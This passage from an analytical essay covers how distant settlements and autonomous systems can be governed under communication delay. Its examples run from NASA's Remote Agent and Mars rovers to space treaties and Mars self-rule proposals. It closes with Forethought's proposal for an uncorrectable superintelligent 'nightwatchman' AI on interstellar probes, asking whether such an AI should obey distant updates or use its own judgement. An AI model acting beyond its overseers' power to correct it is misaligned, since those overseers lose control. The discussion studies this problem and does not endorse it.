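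The main test began on 17 May. The next morning, the team noticed that the program had not switched off the engine as planned. Two of its processes were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. This had never happened in thousands of runs on Earth. Controllers stopped the test, though the spacecraft was in no danger.

The team wrote a patch and designed a new six-hour test overnight. Deep Space 1's managers approved the test but refused the patch because it had had too little testing. Remote Agent ran again on 21 May with the known fault still in it, and completed the remaining objectives. The managers had good reason to worry less about new goals than new code. The team had already tested the program with many different goals, and a change to the code could undermine that testing. The board that reviewed changes to the program before the flight had become stricter for the same reason. It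 rejected 18 of 66 requests overall, but six of the last ten.

Nayak and colleagues believed that the experiment had made NASA missions more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Garret (2012), one of the program's developers, later disagreed. *The Remote Agent Experiment* calls it a technological success but "a political disaster", and states that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since. NASA did use onboard planning on an Earth-orbiting satellite in the 2000s, and Perseverance's scheduler now does some on Mars. But that scheduler arranges activities that people have already specified, a narrower job than Remote Agent's.

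### The decisions that stay on Earth

Software changes on Perseverance still need approval from Earth. Before a 2025 update, the team could not finish testing the new driving features because engineers had taken wheel motors from the test rover for another experiment. Managers sent the update in August anyway, but kept the untested features switched off until the tests were complete. They had reason to be cautious, because an earlier change to the rover's settings, meant to prevent one kind of braking fault, had caused a different fault in the steering motors. Perseverance also has to keep working until a future mission can collect its rock samples. It has received two small software patches, about one every 30 months, while Curiosity received 13 in its first ten years.

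Testing gives the centre much of the control over machines that bonds and the threat of dismissal gave it over company factors. The centre can rehearse an agent's behaviour on a copy before giving it more freedom, which no king could do with a viceroy. But testing has limits, since thousands of rehearsals failed to reveal the fault that caused the deadlock.

Space agencies mostly delegate choices that are quick, local and easy to reverse, such as which side of a rock to pass or when to start a measurement. They keep control over goals, risky manoeuvres and software changes. A drive cannot always be undone, however. The rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009, and R&D World lists this among the hard lessons that explain why planners set routes carefully.

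Agencies also delegate dangerous decisions when they have no alternative. Perseverance's descent to Mars took about seven minutes, less than the time a signal needed to reach Earth, so its software had to choose the landing spot. To avoid hazards closer to the ancient river delta that the scientists wanted to study, it picked a spot several kilometres away, and the rover later had to drive about five kilometres to reach the delta. This is the strongest example of the weak claim, because the choice was irreversible and still had to be made on board.

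A spacecraft that waits for instructions from Earth after a fault must be able to survive the wait. NASA lost the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, five months after engineers sent an update to the wrong address in its memory. A routine adjustment of the solar panels set off a series of alarms, and the spacecraft went into its programmed safe state. A NASA review board found that entering this state turned a battery towards the Sun, where it overheated, and that the safety software did not check for that danger. The update had also left the main antenna pointing the wrong way, so the orbiter could not report its condition before its batteries ran down.

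## What is proposed for settlements beyond Earth

People living on Mars could make many repairs that an orbiter cannot, so they would need fewer instructions from Earth. But they would need far more deliveries. Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually. The settlement would exchange messages with Earth much faster than an overseas colony in 1800 could with its home country, but transport would be much slower and more expensive.

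| What Earth might do | What has to travel | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question in an emergency | a message each way | 6–44 minutes, plus time to decide |
| Annul a law, approve a budget or hear an appeal | a message each way | 6–44 minutes, plus time to decide |
| Switch off equipment by remote control | one message | 3–22 minutes |
| Send an investigator or a new governor | a ship | up to 26 months' wait for a launch, then months of travel |
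| Withhold supplies | nothing | no effect until stores run low |

A crew with a leaking habitat cannot wait for the reply from Earth in the first row of the table, but decisions about laws, budgets and appeals can wait. In the drift example, a centre that takes a week to reply loses 7 if it decides for itself and 25 if it leaves the decision to the governor, so message delay is no reason for Earth to hand over lawmaking. The Privy Council usually took years to disallow an American law, while a government on Earth could disallow a Martian one in a week. It might still choose to delegate because it knew too little about Mars, as Chinese governments did with distant firms even though they could telephone them.

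Control of supplies would give Earth leverage that many colonies escaped once they could feed themselves. Local production would weaken this leverage slowly. In a separate example of Turyshev's, a plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but it still needs imported inputs. Turyshev thinks nobody can yet say when a settlement could become fully independent of Earth. In its dependence, a Mars settlement would be more like Jamaica, which relied on Britain and stayed loyal in 1776, than like Massachusetts.

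A settlement's dependence on supplies from Earth would be hard to use as leverage. The settlement would need large stores in case a delivery failed, so an embargo might take years to work, and by then it would threaten the lives of everyone there. Remote control of equipment, which colonial monarchies did not have, could be a quicker sanction.

### The duty to supervise

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds 115 states, including all those that can launch spacecraft. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, explains how the treaty would apply to a settlement. Article II forbids any state to claim territory in space. But under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has registered and the people in them, so a habitat on Mars would be under the law of the state that registered it, although the ground beneath it would belong to nobody. On the International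 Space Station, which has modules from five owners, the applicable law depends on the module.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to provide "authorization and continuing supervision." Haqq-Misra finds it unclear what this means for long missions and doubts that constant government monitoring of a Mars settlement would be practical.

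The article does not mention prior approval of each act, so supervision could still be possible despite a delay of minutes. A government could set conditions in the launch licence, require regular reports and data, and punish breaches. The historical record suggests that this would be weak where a company writes its own reports, because it can slant them however fast they travel. The company would also own the sensors. To guard against slanted reports, the Persian kings had a satrap's secretary and treasurer report to them separately, and a state could require something similar.

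Inspection would be harder. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's installations after "reasonable advance notice". On Mars the notice would be at least as long as the voyage, which would give settlers plenty of time to hide something. A Spanish visita, an inspection of colonial officials, could begin without warning. An inspector who lived in the settlement could inspect it at any time, but he would depend on the people he was inspecting for air. Governors in colonial America had a milder form of this problem because the assemblies they were supposed to restrain paid their salaries.

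Some companies may reject all supervision. OpenGlobalRights' *Toward multiplanetary existence?* quotes a SpaceX legal agreement that calls Mars "a free planet" and states that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". A contract with customers cannot release the United States from its treaty duties, but this one suggests that SpaceX would dispute how far those duties reach.

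### Independence from the start

Haqq-Misra himself would prefer Mars to be free of Earth, though by agreement and before anyone lands. Haqq-Misra (2014), in *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, proposed five rules, which he developed in his 2022 book *Sovereign Mars*:

- Permanent settlers give up their citizenship on Earth and cannot acquire wealth there.
- Nobody on Earth may trade with Mars or interfere in its development.
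- Scientific exploration may continue only if it does not interfere either.
- Only Martians decide how to use land on Mars.
- Anything that settlers bring becomes Martian, and Earth may not demand resources in return.

He thinks humanity lacks the moral insight to solve its problems, and that a second, separate civilisation might discover values and institutions that Earth could learn from. Delay plays almost no part in his reasoning. He responds to the objection that a colony with support from Earth would be more likely to survive and could become free later. By then, he argues, it would be too late because Earth's interests would have become established.

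History partly supports that reply. Terms set early are hard to change, as the English crown found when it tried to take back powers from its American colonies. But those terms favoured the colonists, and many colonies that began under close control gained self-government anyway.

Greek colonies are the nearest precedent for settlements that are independent from the start, but they could farm and trade. Under Haqq-Misra's rules, Earth may send gifts but receives nothing in return, whereas the organisers of English colonies put up money because their charters let them keep most of the profits. A settlement of 1,000 people would need up to 1,800 tonnes of donated equipment a year, and any donor who could stop giving would have influence over it.

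The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the treaty, although Haqq-Misra considers the two consistent. Article VI requires a state to supervise its companies' activities on Mars, which it could hardly do while refraining from all interference. Changing the treaty would be difficult. Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis in *Sovereignty on Mars* (2025) is that new space treaties will fail because a few spacefaring states can make them ineffective by staying out. A rule that every government and company must give up trade with Mars would face the same obstacle. He now describes the model as "admittedly idealistic" and uses it mainly as a thought experiment.

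### Powers that grow with the settlement

A less drastic plan would transfer powers in stages. Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025), in *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, expect governments that have paid for a settlement to resist losing it. The paper therefore proposes that the two sides agree, ideally before anyone moves there, on the conditions under which a vote for autonomy or independence would count.

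Zhu and Haqq-Misra contrast Quebec with Catalonia. Quebec voted against leaving Canada in 1980 and again, very narrowly, in 1995, and later gained recognition as a nation within Canada. Spain treated Catalonia's 2017 vote as illegal and sent in police. They point out that a government on Earth could not easily send a force to Mars, since ships can generally leave only every 26 months. They think it might instead impose sanctions, disable satellites or attack the settlement's computers.

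In the meantime, the settlement would be "semi-sovereign". The host state would keep defence and treaty obligations, while the settlers gradually took over resources and internal government. For example, they might automatically gain the power to adjust local taxes once their oxygen system had run stably for ten years.

The division of powers resembles Durham's plan for Canada, but the trigger is automatic, whereas London decided case by case and its decisions depended heavily on who the voters would be. Both sides could check an oxygen record more easily than a claim that settlers were ready to govern themselves, but the record would measure only engineering. Natal's settlers could have met a technical test while excluding most of the population from power.

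A small population need not rule out self-government. Zhu and Haqq-Misra suggest starting a settlement with between several thousand and a hundred thousand people, and Western Australia had only about 50,000 settlers when it became self-governing. Agreements made in advance can also be fragile. Britain wrote protection for Aboriginal people into Western Australia's constitution, but agreed to repeal it seven years later. An agreement about Mars would similarly last only while each side had reasons to keep it.

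### Rules between settlements

Mars may have several settlements that answer to different governments, and they would need common rules whatever their relations with Earth. In *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) use the international unions that coordinate telecommunications and post as models. Twenty European states founded the first of these unions in 1865 to make their telegraph networks work together, since a network was much less useful to each state if its rivals stayed out. They chose Switzerland for its headquarters over Paris, where France might have dominated it.

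Ferguson and Haqq-Misra divide the rules into two layers. The Survival Layer covers the standards everyone needs to stay alive, such as radio frequencies, distress signals and connectors for emergency air supplies. These would be rigid, and governments would set them before departure. The Operational Layer covers trade, research and internal politics, where settlements could differ because a mistake would mostly hurt the settlement that made it.

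Rules set in advance work well when communication with Earth is delayed. Settlers don't need to ask Earth which emergency frequency to use if it has been the same for years. British packet captains could likewise act without consulting London because they already had their orders.

Enforcement is less certain. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra expect it to come from mutual dependence, because neighbours would cut off a settlement that broadcast on the wrong frequency and could not help one whose connectors did not fit. They accept that this would work only while settlements needed one another. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the postal union, and used that threat to force new terms on what countries pay to have their mail delivered. A large settlement with its own reserves might bargain in the same way. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra also warn that a rivalry like the one between the United States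 and China could prevent agreement even when survival depended on it.

### Control of air and water

None of these arrangements would protect residents from their own leaders. People on Mars would have to manufacture their air, and anyone who controlled the supply could threaten to cut it off. Zhu and Haqq-Misra discuss the danger that whoever runs the life-support equipment could use it to take away basic freedoms, citing several books on liberty in space that the astrobiologist Charles Cockell has written and edited.

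Ferguson and Haqq-Misra report a dispute over how likely authoritarian rule is in settlements beyond Earth. Waller argues that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian, because they will be small and isolated and will need a single command to survive. Wójtowicz and Szocik think democracy or rule by technical experts is more likely. Nobody has evidence from a real settlement, and evidence from volunteer crews who go home after a year is a poor substitute.

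The colonial record gives some reason to take the warning seriously. In Gailmard's model, English settlers could discourage a greedy governor by leaving land uncleared, which cost the crown revenue. A Mars resident who refused to cooperate would still depend on the settlement's air supply. But leaders would need skilled people to keep the machines running, so technicians might have more bargaining power than planters did.

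A complaint from Mars could reach Earth within an hour, unless the settlement's leaders controlled the radio, but sending anyone in response might take years. Settlers would therefore need protections already in place on Mars, such as several independent air plants and a separate channel for appeals. Both would require money and equipment, and a struggling settlement would be tempted to do without them.

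The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against founding settlements at all. Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), a critical review of his book of the same name, describes his central argument as being that people should pursue technologies that offer great rewards at minor risk and forbid those, including space colonies, whose risks outweigh their benefits. The reviewer replies that every technology can do great good or great harm, depending on who uses it.

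The historical record suggests that a colony is hard to control once founded, since governing centres often lost powers they had meant to keep. But a ban on space settlement would also have to be enforced, against every government and company able to launch a spacecraft. The record cannot show whether the benefits of settlement would outweigh the risks.

### Other stars

Earth could not supervise a colony near another star in any ordinary sense, because exchanging messages with even the nearest one would take at least 8.4 years. If Earth followed the simple rule of responding in proportion to the reported trouble, it could control only problems that took about six years or more to double in size. A war or an epidemic would be over long before advice arrived.

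The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a central government that valued its rules highly might forbid people to leave, because it saw no other safe policy. He expects a strong world government to develop over the coming centuries, because people want it to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could abandon its rules and eventually outcompete the places that kept them. Requiring approval from the centre would be impractical over such distances, and including colonists in government as equals would slow it down enormously. Even if the government controlled every other colony, a single one that escaped and kept expanding could undo that success.

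Hanson uses this partly to explain why aliens might have stayed near home, but that explanation is much more speculative than the argument about control. The argument resembles the reversed middle claim, in which a centre keeps tight control over distant places, or avoids having them, because it cannot discipline anyone there. It depends on a world government that is strong enough to stop every departure and still cares about losing control thousands of years later.

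One of Hanson's readers suggests in a comment that the centre might send a governor and a garrison to each star, but questions why the governor would obey when replacements would take generations to arrive. Pay and the threat of dismissal, which could reach a trading company's agent within a year or two, would mean nothing to him. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* describes another option, which is to send ships to collect resources and return without founding a settlement, though the centre would have to trust the ships to do so.

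If some colonists escape the centre's control, its wishes may stop mattering at the frontier. In *Burning the cosmic commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that selection would eventually determine how colonists there behave, because those who spread fastest would predominate. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) asks whether political union between stars is really hopeless, and whether isolated colonies might slide into dictatorship or break up into warring states, but leaves both questions open.

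Very fast travel would help the traveller more than the government. Reiss (2025) notes in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that someone moving close to the speed of light could visit the centre of the galaxy and return only a few decades older. More than 50,000 years would have passed on Earth, so a returning envoy would probably find nobody who remembered the mission.

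### Minds that run faster than ours

Settlers on other worlds might be AI systems or computer copies of human minds, and they might think much faster than people do, which would make communication delays feel longer. To a mind running a thousand times as fast as ours, the Moon's 2.6-second round trip would feel like 43 minutes. A message from Mars would seem to take 2 to 15 days, about as long as North Atlantic mail took in 1860. At a million times our speed, the message from Mars would seem to take 6 to 42 years.

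In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson says a signal's round trip to the Moon would seem to take two months (the correct figure is about one month) to minds running a million times as fast as ours. He imagines such minds living in separate cultures, each in a sphere with a radius of 300 metres, so that no delay in conversation would seem longer than two seconds to them. Hanson replies in *Henson On Ems* that most of this is reasonable if competition pushes minds to run as fast as they can and if the range of easy conversation sets the size of a culture.

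According to *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, communication across the Earth would be about as slow for minds running a million times faster than ours as it was for people before the telegraph. For minds running a billion times faster, the delays would resemble those of prehistory, and a world government would be unlikely or impossible.

Several readers object in the comments that a fast mind could wait, or pause itself until the answer came. That seems right for a single mind, but waiting does not help if rivals keep acting in the meantime. Another reader gives trading computers as an existing example. They decide so quickly that prices change before a message can travel more than a few kilometres, so they cannot usefully consult machines farther away.

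How well Earth can govern a settlement depends on how fast conditions there change while a message travels. If a settlement's affairs changed a thousand times as fast, the break-even delay in the drift example would shrink from 25 days to 36 minutes. A message takes 6 to 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so Earth should keep control when the planets are close and delegate when they are far apart. This would apply to markets, software and agreements between the minds, but not to physical processes such as growing crops or drilling for ice, which would take as long as before.

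### Fixing a settlement's aims before it leaves

If a centre cannot correct an automated settlement later, it can try to give it the right aims at the start. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a few universal rules. This "nightwatchman" would stop the colony from seizing others' resources, causing suffering on an enormous scale, or triggering a physical catastrophe that could spread across the universe, if one is possible. It would be stronger than anyone else in the colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Within these rules, the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked.

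Enforcement would be on board because punishment from far away would come too late. News of a conquest in one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next. In a footnote, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Three months is too low a limit, since Britain and Spain both governed places with longer delays, but no empire has had to wait even a decade for an answer.

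Forethought discusses three main objections to its own proposal:

- A bad set of rules might become permanent. If the rules were easy to change, on the other hand, someone could change them for the worse.
- One flaw could affect every colony if all the nightwatchmen were identical. Using different designs would limit the damage but raise the chance that at least one of them fails.
- The nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom.

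The closest precedent for the nightwatchman is the Persian garrison commander. These commanders were supposed to restrain the satrap for the king, but some helped Cyrus the Younger recruit a rebel army. A nightwatchman could not take a bribe if its aims were truly fixed. Its makers could also test it in ways that no king could test an officer, although thousands of test runs on Earth did not reveal the fault that stopped Remote Agent.

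Updates to nightwatchmen would bring back the problem of distant orders. Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept changes from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote. An update might be centuries old when it arrived, and the nightwatchman would have to judge whether it was genuine and still made sense. Spanish officials could set aside orders that local conditions had made harmful, but a nightwatchman that had to obey regardless could not. If it could use its own judgement, it would have authority over the colony that the people who sent it could not take back.

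Even an AI whose aims never changed could come into conflict with the centre, because people on Earth might change theirs. In the drift example, the disagreement b would start at zero and grow over the centuries, even if the agent remained as loyal as when it left.

Forethought concludes that colonists should not be free to leave and govern themselves entirely, and it would delay departures until the rules and the technology were ready. It supports having a nightwatchman enforce a narrow code, but would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only that code.
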